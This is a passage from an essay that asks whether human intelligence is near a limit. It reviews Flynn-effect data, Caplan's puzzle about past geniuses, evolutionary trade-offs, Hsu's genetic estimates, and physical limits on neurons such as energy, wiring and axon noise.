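Other countries have seen reversals too. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a synthesis that found falling scores in 13 countries. But Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found that Austrians improved between 2005 and 2018 in every ability tested. They also note that an apparent decline in France disappeared on reanalysis, because some questions had worked differently for the two generations. Part of the Norwegian fall may have a similar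 cause. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions outdated vocabulary questions and young men who rely on digital tools for arithmetic.

How much general ability rose is also in doubt. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive editions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. If only *g* had risen, scores should have risen most on the parts of the test most closely tied to *g*. Instead, puzzles and other non-verbal tasks improved more than their connection with *g* would predict, and verbal tasks improved less.

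Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, compare generational changes in IQ scores to the results of a decathlete who trains for a single event. The athlete's total rises for a while and then falls as the other nine events suffer, although the athlete has only become more specialised. Their data do not support this explanation, because the links between different abilities did not weaken among the 204 Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers they studied. They also mention a simpler explanation for the slowdown, that better food and medicine have already done most of what they can in rich countries, in which case the slowdown would not be evidence of a limit on what a brain can do.

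### Caplan's puzzle

In a 2017 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why past thinkers do not look mediocre if test scores have risen so much. He could think of nobody in the twentieth century who clearly surpassed Plato, Aristotle, Descartes, Hume, Kant or Gauss. Yet modern thinkers come from a much larger population, can learn from their predecessors' mistakes, and include women, who had little chance to become known in earlier centuries. Caplan suspected that properly correcting for these advantages would leave the best minds since 1900 "decidedly inferior".

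Galton estimated that England in his day had six men between thirty and eighty who ranked above grade G. If the average rose by one grade, there would be 82, and if it rose by two, there would be 1,355. The Flynn effect amounts to a rise of more than two and a half grades. If real ability had risen that much across the whole population, a country the size of Victorian England should now have hundreds of times as many people at the level of the greatest Victorians.

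Caplan's favoured answer was poverty. Most great thinkers came from well-fed families, so the end of hunger would have helped everyone else but not people like them. But Caplan also quoted Flynn's evidence against this. If better food caused the gains, they should be concentrated among low scorers. They were in Denmark, Spain and Norway, but in France, the Netherlands and the United States people at every level gained about equally. Wai and Putallaz (2011), in *The Flynn effect puzzle*, examined 1.7 million scores of American schoolchildren and found that the top 5% improved about as fast as the rest. But the top 5% starts at an IQ of about 125, so this finding is very weak evidence about people who are one in a million.

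Flynn's own interpretation, which Caplan calls moderately optimistic, seems to explain more. Flynn thought people had become much better at abstract and hypothetical reasoning without becoming generally smarter. Aristotle and Descartes practised that kind of reasoning all their lives. Teaching it to every child raises the average a great deal but does much less for the few who would have mastered it anyway.

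Caplan admits that the puzzle also depends on his impression of how clever various authors were. One reader asked him which of Gauss's works he had read, and which recent mathematician he had compared them with. Another recalled finding mistakes in the famous philosophers while still at school, and being baffled by twentieth-century philosophers.

### What a bell curve predicts

Suppose that nothing about human ability has changed since antiquity except the number of people. The ablest person alive should still be more able today, simply because there are more people, and on a normal curve we can estimate by how much. In a population of N people, the top person stands at about the level z that one person in N exceeds:

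$$1 - \Phi(z) = \frac{1}{N}$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of people who fall below z standard deviations above the mean. Solving for z gives these values:

| Population | Top person, in standard deviations above the mean | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 (free-born Athenians, by Galton's count) | 4.2 | 164 |
| 100 million (a low estimate for the world in Aristotle's time) | 5.6 | 184 |
| 8 billion (roughly the world today) | 6.3 | 195 |
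| 1 trillion | 7.0 | 206 |

Multiplying the world's population by eighty thus raises the expected highest intelligence by about 0.7 standard deviations, or 11 IQ points. The gain is small because people become rarer at a faster rate further above the mean. People two standard deviations above the mean are about seven times rarer than people one above it, but people six above it are nearly three hundred times rarer than people five above it. The odds would be eighty to one that the most intelligent person in the two populations combined is alive today, but that person would be only slightly ahead of the most intelligent person in antiquity.

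The expected gain among famous people is probably less than 11 points, because we identify exceptional people by their achievements rather than by testing everyone. Suppose that achievement has a correlation of 0.5 with intelligence, and that the rest depends on persistence, health, interests and luck. The greatest achiever among 100 million people would then be 2.8 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, half as far as in achievement. Among 8 billion people the figure would be 3.2, a difference of about 5 IQ points. We should therefore expect to see little improvement in the best minds even if intelligence has no ceiling.

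The exact figures are not very reliable, because nobody has tested whether intelligence follows a normal curve so far from the average. Test-makers adjust their scales to produce that curve using samples of a few thousand people, which seldom include anyone beyond 3.5 standard deviations, so an IQ of 195 is an extrapolation. If extreme ability is more common than the curve implies, today's best minds should be further ahead of the ancients than these figures suggest. They should be closer if it is less common, which could be because intelligence has a ceiling.

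### Why past genius is hard to judge

Schooling complicates the comparison most. Cooley looked up the early lives of about seventy of Europe's most distinguished poets, philosophers and men of letters, and found none who had missed an elementary education. Most Europeans could not read until the nineteenth century, so they never had a chance to join such a list. Loeb argues that early civilizations advanced by finding and training such neglected talent.

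The calculation should count only people with access to education. If one person in a hundred had it in Aristotle's time and half the world has it now, the relevant populations are 1 million and 4 billion, and the expected gain at the top doubles to 22 points. Today's best thinkers should then be noticeably ahead, which makes it more puzzling that they don't seem to be.

But the best-known discoveries have already been made. Someone as able as Newton must now work on something harder, in a specialty that few outsiders can follow. *Peak Intelligence* (2019) describes science as a field in which problems get harder as methods improve, so researchers work harder for smaller returns. The same ability then produces less impressive results. Several of Caplan's readers gave this answer, and one suggested that thousands of people alive today could have discovered calculus or relativity if they had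 been born early enough.

Fame takes time to accumulate, which also favours people who died long ago. Cooley observed that critics did not rank Shakespeare with the great classical writers until the nineteenth century, some two hundred years after his death. Greek works have been sorted for more than two thousand years, and copyists had little reason to preserve mediocre books. Socrates wrote nothing, and we know him mainly through admirers who were gifted writers.

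Pearson tried to correct for the advantage that later thinkers get from inherited knowledge by asking whether the ablest people of one age could grasp the subtlest ideas of another. He was sure that Kant and Einstein could have followed Socrates, but gravely doubted that Socrates could have followed them. He insisted that accumulated knowledge had nothing to do with this, but he had no way to separate knowledge from intelligence. Einstein grew up in a culture that had studied Greek philosophy for centuries, while Socrates was never taught algebra. A fair test would give an Athenian child a modern education.

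### How large a change would be visible

Some people who lived more than two thousand years ago produced mathematics and philosophy that specialists still study with respect, so the best minds of antiquity cannot have been far below today's best. The historical record may also be evidence against a very large rise since then, but this is uncertain, because there might now be many more brilliant people, spread across thousands of specialties in which few become famous.

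A change of 10 or 20 IQ points among the best minds would leave no clear trace. It would be smaller than the disagreement between Galton and Cooley over the same fourteen Athenians. We would have a few celebrated names from each century and no agreed way to rank them whether human ability had a hard limit or rose slowly without one.

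## Why evolution might stop before intelligence reaches its limit

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving offspring, and that is seldom the highest possible value of a trait. So even if human intelligence has not changed for thousands of years, brains may not have reached their limit, which weakens the plateau argument. In the 1880s an American naturalist kept taking eggs from the nest of a flicker, a woodpecker that normally stops after six to eight, and the bird laid 71 eggs in 73 days. Flickers can lay far more eggs than they usually do, but a pair can feed only so many chicks.

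The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Let b(x) be the benefit, in surviving offspring, of having intelligence x, and let c(x) be the cost. Selection stops raising intelligence at the level x* where one more step brings as much cost as benefit:

$$b'(x^*) = c'(x^*)$$

This equation does not include the highest intelligence a brain could have, so x* could be just below that limit or far below it. If the costs fell, x* would rise.

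### Energy and childbirth

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's body mass but uses about 20% of the energy, according to *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), by the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is 400. A brain that needed a quarter more would use another 100 kilocalories, about the amount in a banana. This is trivial for anyone with plenty of food, but in a hungry season it could have caused a hunter-gatherer to lose a pregnancy. Babies make the problem worse, since a newborn's brain uses about 60% of the baby's energy.

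A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. The brain could do more of its growing after birth, but a longer helpless infancy used to be dangerous. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that reliable food and caesarean sections have greatly reduced all these drawbacks of a larger brain, so the drawbacks may explain why brains stopped growing where they did, but not how large a working brain could be.

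Breeding experiments suggest that brains can change quickly and that the change has drawbacks. Researchers in Sweden bred guppies, a small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the two groups differed by 9% in brain size after two generations. By the fifth generation, the groups differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons.

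It is less clear whether the larger brains made the guppies smarter. Large-brained females did better in a learning task, but the biologists Healy and Rowe disputed what this meant. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their original interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The title of a later study states its result: *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

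The large-brained guppies tended to have fewer young. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better among predators, but large-brained males did not. The best brain size for a guppy therefore seems to depend on its sex and on how many predators live in its stream.

Better learning has drawbacks in other animals too. *The quick are the dead* reviews experiments in which fruit flies bred to learn well had shorter lives and competed less successfully as larvae. It also reports an original study in which pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer in the wild. The drawbacks can be small, however. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning that lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary wasps. Their learning ability still fell back towards its original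 level once selection stopped, which suggests that fast learning had a drawback too small for the other tests to detect.

### Trade-offs between abilities

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that improving one mental ability often makes another worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?* illustrates this trade-off with height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts could not pump blood that high.

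Even a single ability can be too strong. Someone picking berries might find half of the remaining berries on a bush every minute and need five minutes to walk to the next bush. They would collect the most berries per hour by leaving each bush after about 2 minutes and 40 seconds, with 84% of its berries picked. If they concentrated so well that they stayed for ten minutes, they would get almost every berry but collect about 40% fewer per hour. Drugs that improve concentration show something similar. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that the stimulant modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs.

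Memory may have a similar trade-off. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at recognising faces, because he noticed every change of expression and the same face kept looking different to him. He is only one unusual case, and a good memory does not generally come with such problems.

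The main evidence against strong trade-offs is Spearman's finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If a better memory usually came at the expense of reasoning, we would expect people with better memories to reason worse. But trade-offs could still exist within each brain. Some people may have healthier brains that make them better at everything, which would hide the trade-offs when we compare people. Similarly, a family that spends more on its house has less left for its car, yet families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because some families are richer.

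### Mutations and chance

One reason why some brains may be healthier is that people carry different numbers of harmful mutations. Selection removes these mutations, but new ones keep arising, and the two processes balance when the frequency of damaged copies of a gene is roughly

$$q \approx \frac{\mu}{s}$$

where μ is the chance that a new mutation damages the gene in one generation, and s is the share of offspring that a carrier loses because of it. If μ is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1%, one copy in a thousand is damaged. Suppose that intelligence depends on 5,000 such genes. Everyone has two copies of each, so an average person carries ten damaged ones. Selection could favour intelligence forever without bringing this number to zero, and a person with none would be above the average that evolution can maintain.

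The physicist Stephen Hsu found a hint of this pattern in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). Pairs of people with below-average cognitive ability tended to differ at more places in their DNA than pairs with above-average ability, as we would expect if the rarer version of a gene usually does harm. But Hsu had data from only a few thousand people, and the results were noisy.

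Chance, or genetic drift, can also keep a useful variant from spreading, especially in a small population. Selection has little effect on a variant that changes the number of offspring by a fraction smaller than about 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size. Geneticists commonly put Nₑ at around 10,000 for most of human history, which makes the threshold 1 in 20,000. If intelligence depended on ten thousand equally important variants, a single good copy would add about one-seventieth of a standard deviation. Chance would then dominate only if a whole standard deviation of intelligence raised the number of surviving children by less than about 0.35%. Drift is therefore a poor explanation for a plateau if intelligence was as useful to our ancestors as the plateau argument assumes.

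### Old designs and too little time

Evolution works by modifying what already exists, so it can get stuck when every small change makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may work against the intermediate steps. The vertebrate eye is another example. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their fibres run behind the cells, but no series of small improvements seems to lead from our arrangement to theirs.

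Sexual reproduction makes large redesigns harder still. If two rare variants are useful only together, a parent who has both will often pass on just one. Hsu argues that selection therefore works mostly through variants that help on their own. Evolution also can't use some materials, because living cells build with proteins in water. Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution probably could never have added silicon chips to a brain, however useful they might have been.

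Finally, there may not have been enough time. The number of generations that a variant needs to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies is about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln 9999}{s}$$

where s is now the variant's advantage. Bostrom and Sandberg give the results for two cases. With an advantage of 0.1%, it takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. With an advantage of 10%, it takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Farming began only about 480 generations ago, so a slightly useful mutation that arose in an early farmer would still be rare.

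A trait can change much faster when selection acts on many variants that are already common, as happened with the guppies in two generations. So lack of time could explain why no important new mutation for intelligence has spread since the Ice Age, but it doesn't explain why the genetic score for intelligence tests in West Eurasia rose for thousands of years and then stopped.

### Crows, dolphins and octopuses

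Other clever animals have also stopped, at levels below ours. Our last common ancestor with crows lived more than 300 million years ago, and with octopuses more than 500 million years ago, so these lineages mostly became clever independently. Each faces its own obstacles to greater intelligence. A crow has to carry its brain in flight. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than a rat, but most species live for only a year or two, so a brain that took ten years to train would be useless to them. They also die soon after breeding, so parents can't teach their young. Bottlenose dolphins have larger brains than we do, but their flippers are poorly suited to making tools, and fires can't be lit underwater.

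Dolphins also show how the plateau argument can fail. Fossil skulls suggest that some of their relatives already had very large brains for their bodies about 15 million years ago. By three million years ago, before hominin brains had grown much, dolphins had been clever for a long time without getting much cleverer. The plateau argument would then have put the ceiling at about the level of a dolphin, but one lineage of apes later went well past it.

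Several lineages stopped at roughly the level of apes and crows, which may still be significant. Perhaps the drawbacks of intelligence increase steeply there, or more intelligence brings no further benefit until a species has language. Evolution would then often stop at that level, but our own ancestors went past it, so it is not a limit on brains. Evidence from other animals cannot show whether the human level is another such stopping point or a firmer limit.

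### Miles's two ceilings

Miles tries to explain both why animals stopped below us and why we stopped where we did. Miles builds on the work of the biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed eight major transitions in the history of life, the last of which was human language. The argument goes:

1. Cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, so they can live together only in small groups. The need to keep groups stable holds animal intelligence at a low level.
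2. Our ancestors escaped this first ceiling when they developed language and shared concepts, which let thousands of strangers cooperate.
3. After that, culture held groups together instead of genes. Natural selection had nothing left to work on, so it stopped making humans smarter. This is the second ceiling.
4. Any other species that made the same transition would stop at the same point.

Therefore intelligent aliens would be about as intelligent as we are.

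For the first step, Miles compares wildebeest, which gather in tens of thousands, with baboons, whose groups reach a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees, whose groups rarely exceed a hundred. But three species are not much evidence, and broader comparisons have found the opposite. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Later researchers found that diet predicts brain size better than group size does, so Dunbar's explanation is also in doubt. Neither result suggests that clever primates need small groups.

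The first step also has a theoretical problem, because a clever cheat who leaves more offspring will spread the genes for cleverness even if the group suffers. Miles says elsewhere in the essay that selection between individuals is stronger than selection between groups in almost every situation. And once cheats become common, the ability to catch them becomes more valuable, which should favour more intelligence. Group stability could stop this process only if groups collapsed so often that cheats usually lost more than they gained.

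The second step is easier to accept, although Miles's estimate that such a transition happens to one species in a billion is based on a single planet. Species also share ancestors, so they are not a billion independent trials.

The third step conflicts with ancient DNA from West Eurasia, in which Akbari and colleagues found hundreds of variants under selection long after people had language, farms and towns. Selection on the immune system and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Hawks argues that culture sped up evolution. Farming brought new foods and diseases, and a population a hundred times larger produced a hundred times as many useful mutations. Genes for digesting milk in adulthood, for example, spread only among people who relied on dairy animals.

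Miles could reply that milk and disease have little to do with intelligence. The score for intelligence tests also rose, but it may not measure what selection was acting on. Still, culture would have hidden intelligence from selection only if intelligence had stopped affecting how many of a person's children survived, and there is reason to doubt that it did. The economic historian Gregory Clark found in English wills from around 1600 that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Wealth is far from the same as intelligence, but the two are probably at least slightly related.

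If selection on intelligence had ended, we should expect harmful mutations to build up, as in Crabtree's theory, and intelligence to decline instead of levelling off. Miles's argument requires selection to be too weak to raise intelligence but strong enough to keep it from falling.

The fourth step would not follow even if the first three were sound. How much intelligence a species needs for large-scale cooperation probably depends on its other traits. A species with clumsy hands or a short life might need a better brain than ours before it could build up a culture, and its intelligence would then stop evolving at a higher level than ours.

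Even then, the conclusion would cover only evolved minds. Miles writes that we must be the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally". He separately warns that machines developed by evolution-like methods will lack compassion, but he puts no limit on how capable they could be. The argument does not even cover a species that controls its own breeding. The wasps became faster learners because researchers chose which ones reproduced, whether or not natural selection would have favored the same ones.

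### The first species able to build a civilization

A species that builds a civilization as soon as it is clever enough will do so with close to the minimum intelligence required. Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he calls us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*).

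Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* makes this argument with rough dates. The brains of rat-like animals took about 50 million years to evolve into chimpanzee brains, and about another 5 million to become human brains. Farming began only 12,000 years ago. That is about 0.2% of the time since our ancestors had brains like a chimpanzee's, so evolution has had little opportunity to take us past the level at which civilization became possible. It would be a strange coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum that physics allows.

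The weak point is the assumption that civilization starts as soon as a species is clever enough. Human brains had reached their present size and shape long before anyone farmed. People then took up farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the Ice Age. This suggests that they had been capable of it for some time but had needed a better climate or a larger population. We may therefore be some way above the minimum intelligence needed for civilization.

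Building a civilization also takes more than intelligence. For all we know, some dolphins are clever enough to run a civilization but have no way of building one. We would be the most intelligent species on Earth whether or not we were near the limit, since the first species to build a civilization is also the first able to ask how close it is. The argument is best understood as a reason not to infer from our rank on Earth that we are likely to be near the top of what is possible. It leaves open how much room there is above us.

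### When people can improve on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg proposed a way to judge whether people could improve on a trait that evolution had shaped. Their test, the "evolutionary optimality challenge", is to explain why we have not already evolved the proposed improvement if it would be so good for us. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) returns to the same question. In the original chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg allow three kinds of answer, and greater intelligence seems to qualify under all of them.

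- **Circumstances have changed.** A hungrier brain or a larger head was dangerous for our ancestors but is less dangerous with plenty of food and modern medicine. Reading and advanced mathematics are also far more useful now than they were in the Stone Age.
- **People want different things from what selection favours.** In many modern societies, people with higher IQs have fewer children. Selection may then work against intelligence even where people value it.
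- **Evolution lacked the means.** Engineers can use materials that cells cannot make, and can plan several changes at once when each of them would be harmful alone.

A good explanation for why evolution left out an improvement removes only one reason to doubt the improvement. A drug that makes the brain use more energy could still cause seizures. If nobody can explain the omission, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution, because the reason may be a side effect that nobody has noticed yet. They would be suspicious of a pill that reduced the need for sleep, since sleep does more than save energy.

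The plateau argument asks the same question and assumes that there is only one answer, namely that greater intelligence is impossible.

### Hsu's estimate of the room left

Hsu tried to work out how much more intelligence the existing human gene variants could produce. Suppose that N places in the genome affect intelligence, and that each has a good and a bad version, equally common and equally important. Everyone has two copies of each place, so a person can have between 0 and 2N good versions. The average is N, and the standard deviation is √(N/2), just as it would be for the number of heads in 2N coin tosses. Someone with only good versions would therefore be this many standard deviations above the average:

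$$\frac{2N - N}{\sqrt{N/2}} = \sqrt{2N}$$

Hsu estimates that N is about 10,000, which gives 141 standard deviations. His simplified version of the calculation gives about 100. By comparison, he puts John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, at about 6. Nobody like the ideal person could have been born by luck, because the odds against getting all 20,000 good copies are 2^20,000 to one, a number with about 6,000 digits, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived.

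Taken literally, the result is absurd. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points, and the ideal person would have an IQ of 1,600. No test could make that number meaningful. Height shows the problem more clearly. Hsu estimates that about as many variants affect height as affect IQ, so the same calculation predicts a man more than ten metres tall, whose heart and bones would fail long before he reached that height.

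The calculation goes wrong because it assumes the variants' effects keep adding up. Hsu gives good reasons to think they do among ordinary people, but part of his explanation is that harmful variants are fairly rare, so most people have few combinations in which one could change the effect of another. Someone with every good version would have many combinations that no researcher has observed. A variant that slightly speeds up brain growth might help on its own but be disastrous alongside a thousand others like it.

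The answer also depends heavily on how common the good versions are. In another of Hsu's examples, the average person has 1,000 bad versions out of 10,000, and someone with 100 fewer is 3 standard deviations above average. Removing all 1,000 would add 30 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the first figure.

Hsu's weaker claim is that a person with some combination of existing genetic variants would be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person. This requires the variants' effects to add up only to about 12 standard deviations, and plant breeders have produced changes on that scale. After more than 100 generations of selecting maize for high or low oil content, the two strains differed by 32 times the original standard deviation, and the high strain's oil content was still rising. Oil content is a much simpler trait than intelligence, though, and cultivated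 maize can survive harmful side effects that would kill a wild plant.

Chickens may be the best guide to how far intelligence could rise. Hsu notes that their wild ancestors laid about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. Natural selection had left egg-laying far below its biological limit, and probably no wild bird had ever laid at the modern rate. A hen needs about 25 hours to form an egg, so breeders are now close to that limit, and hens often break bones because so much of their calcium goes into eggshells. Human intelligence could plausibly rise well above its present range in the same way, with some harm to the rest of the body, before it reached a limit in the brain itself.

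## Physical limits on brains made of neurons

Evolution may have stopped well below what a brain can do, but the limit could also be not far above us. The best-known case for such a biological ceiling is Douglas Fox's July 2011 cover story in Scientific American, which drew heavily on the work of Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge. Fox argued that physics soon makes each of the obvious ways to improve a brain impractical.

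A neuron receives signals from other neurons and sends its own as spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a thin fibre called an axon. A spike normally travels the whole length of the axon, and at the far end it affects other neurons through contact points called synapses. A brain could therefore improve by having more neurons, more connections, faster signals, or smaller cells packed closer together.

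### More neurons

Extra neurons need extra energy, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the energy we burn at rest. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, about 80% of the energy is used for communication. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* reports that the whole brain uses about 15 watts and that power use rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons would then require about 310 more kilocalories a day.

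This limit comes from the food supply rather than from neurons themselves, and it can be raised. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps other great apes from having more neurons, and that our ancestors overcame this shortage. In the simulations in *A model for brain life history evolution*, preparing food with tools or fire could have been enough on its own to allow a substantial increase in brain size.

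Space is a harder problem. In most groups of mammals, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, partly so that each neuron can reach more of the others. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons. Jon Kaas of Vanderbilt University and colleagues found in 2007 that primates largely avoid this problem, because most of their cortical neurons are hardly larger in species with bigger brains. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons.

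Fox used the traditional figure of 100 billion neurons in a human brain, which had no clear source. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory replaced it with 86 billion. Her method turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains those that belong to neurons, and counts them in small samples. But Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure comes from the brains of four men, with counts from 79 to 95 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Because so few brains were counted, Goriely concludes that the true average could be between 61 and 99 billion.

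This uncertainty makes little difference to the comparison with rodents. Fox reports that a rodent would need a 45 kg brain to hold 100 billion neurons. By the same rule, it would need about 36 kg for 86 billion and 22 kg for 61 billion, while our brains weigh about 1.4 kg. Rodents are an extreme case, but *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for non-primate mammals in general. That rule implies a brain of about 7 kg for 86 billion neurons, still five times the weight of ours.

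The location of the neurons also matters. The minke whale's brain weighed 2.7 kg and had 57 billion neurons, but 54 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Its cortex had only 3.2 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum.

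These counts fit the theory that we owe our intelligence to our many cortical neurons, but other researchers got very different numbers by counting cells in thin slices of tissue. They estimated 13 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale. If the second figure is right, having more cortical neurons than a human is not enough for human intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high figures to too little sampling, and their group had predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale. Their own result comes from half the brain of a single minke whale.

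### More connections

If every unit in a brain had a direct link to every other, the number of links C would depend on the number of units U as follows:

$$C = U(U-1)$$

If every unit in a network were linked to every other, a thousand units would need about one million links and two thousand would need about four million, so the wiring would soon take up more room than the units. Large brains avoid this by grouping neurons into modules with many links inside them and few between them. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from one module to any other in about two steps.

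The few long links seem especially valuable. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with shorter paths between their brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In a study of only 29 people, Edward Bullmore's group at Cambridge found a similar pattern for working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once.

Even with this economy, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. Most long-distance axons run through the white matter beneath the cortex. Hofman reports that white matter makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. In a primate brain of 3,000 cm³, about twice the size of ours, white matter would take up roughly half the volume.

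More links also mean longer distances. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, calculated what would happen at the extremes. If M elements each connect directly to I others, the number of steps between any two of them is about:

$$P = \frac{\log M}{\log I}$$

They assumed 10^15 elements, a delay of about 2 milliseconds at each step, and axons that carry signals at 10 metres per second. Their results are rough:

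| Direct links per element | Steps | Width of the brain | Delay at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (similar to a human brain) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| All the others | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

When neurons have very few connections, signals spend most of their time at synapses, but as the number of connections grows, travel between neurons comes to take up most of the time. Our brains are near the balance between these two delays, so a large increase in connections would make them slower.

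### Faster signals

Wider axons carry signals faster because current flows more easily along them. But in a bare axon, speed rises only with the square root of the width, so an axon twice as wide is about 40% faster. It also has twice as much membrane, so twice as many charged atoms enter during each spike, and the cell uses twice the energy to pump them out. For the same length, it takes up four times the space.

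The extra space that wider axons take up can cancel the gain in speed. If a brain consisted entirely of bare axons and they all doubled in width, the brain would have four times the volume and be 1.59 times as wide (the cube root of four). Signals would travel 1.41 times as fast over 1.59 times the distance, so they would take 12% longer to cross the brain.

Myelin, a fatty insulation around many of the longer axons, makes the trade-off less severe. According to Cochrane and colleagues, it speeds up an axon's signals about tenfold without changing the width of the fibre inside. With myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width. If all the axons in the imaginary brain had myelin, doubling their width would increase the overall speed by 26%, but the brain would still be four times the size. Cochrane and colleagues get nearly the same figure, which they reduce to 15% after allowing for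 the extra blood vessels.

Hofman describes a brain with a few thick axons that cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds and many thinner ones that take longer. Adding more thick axons would help only up to a point, because if the bundle between the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep every connection without any extra delay, it would push the halves further apart.

### Smaller cells

Smaller cells would help with all these problems, because they would use less energy and shorten the distances. Laughlin and his colleague Aldo Faisal identified a limit on how thin axons can get. It comes from ion channels, proteins in the axon's membrane that act as gates for charged atoms. Even at rest, the random motion of molecules sometimes opens a channel by accident, and in a very thin axon this can produce a false signal:

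1. The inside of a resting axon has a negative charge relative to the outside, and nearly all its sodium channels are closed.
2. One channel opens by accident. Positively charged sodium flows in and makes the inside less negative.
3. In a wide axon, the charge spreads along the fibre and the voltage hardly changes before the channel closes. In a thin axon, the charge cannot spread as easily, because resistance along the fibre rises as its cross-section shrinks. Halving the width quadruples the resistance, so the voltage near the open channel changes much more.
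4. If the voltage crosses a threshold, neighbouring channels open too, let in more sodium and trigger the channels beyond them.
5. A full spike now travels down the axon, and the neurons at the other end cannot tell it from a real signal.

In simulations, Faisal and Laughlin (2002, *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*) found that a single open channel can set off a spike in an axon thinner than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A less sensitive channel would open at random less often, but a neuron would need more energy to open it to send a signal.

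Laughlin told Fox that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres, but his published limit is lower. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes a 2005 paper by Faisal, Laughlin and John White in which false spikes reached one every 50 seconds at widths of 150 to 300 nanometres. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) found about one a second at 200 nanometres and put the point where communication breaks down at 80 to 100 nanometres. The range Laughlin gave Fox is therefore closer to the width at which false spikes start to matter than to the width at which axons stop working.

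This leaves some room for improvement. The axons that form local connections in the cortex are about 300 nanometres wide on average. At 100 nanometres they would take up a ninth of the space, though signals would travel at little more than half the speed. Noise also reduces the information that spikes carry long before communication breaks down. In a simulated axon 200 nanometres wide, random variation in spike timing reduced the information each spike carried from 3.5 bits to 2.6 over a distance of 2 millimetres.

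Recent images show that some axons have stretches thinner than the simulated limit. Griswold, Bonilla-Quintana and colleagues (2024), in *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function*, froze mouse brain tissue under high pressure, which preserves its shape better than the usual chemicals do. Bare axons looked like strings of pearls, with swellings about 200 nanometres wide joined by stretches only about 60 nanometres wide.

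This does not refute the noise limit, because Griswold and colleagues did not study false spikes and the thin stretches are less than half a micrometre long. If we treat each swelling and each thin stretch as a cylinder, the whole axon resists current about as much as a uniform one 80 nanometres wide, which would put it at the simulated limit. But Faisal and Laughlin simulated axons of constant width, so the exact limit for real ones is uncertain.

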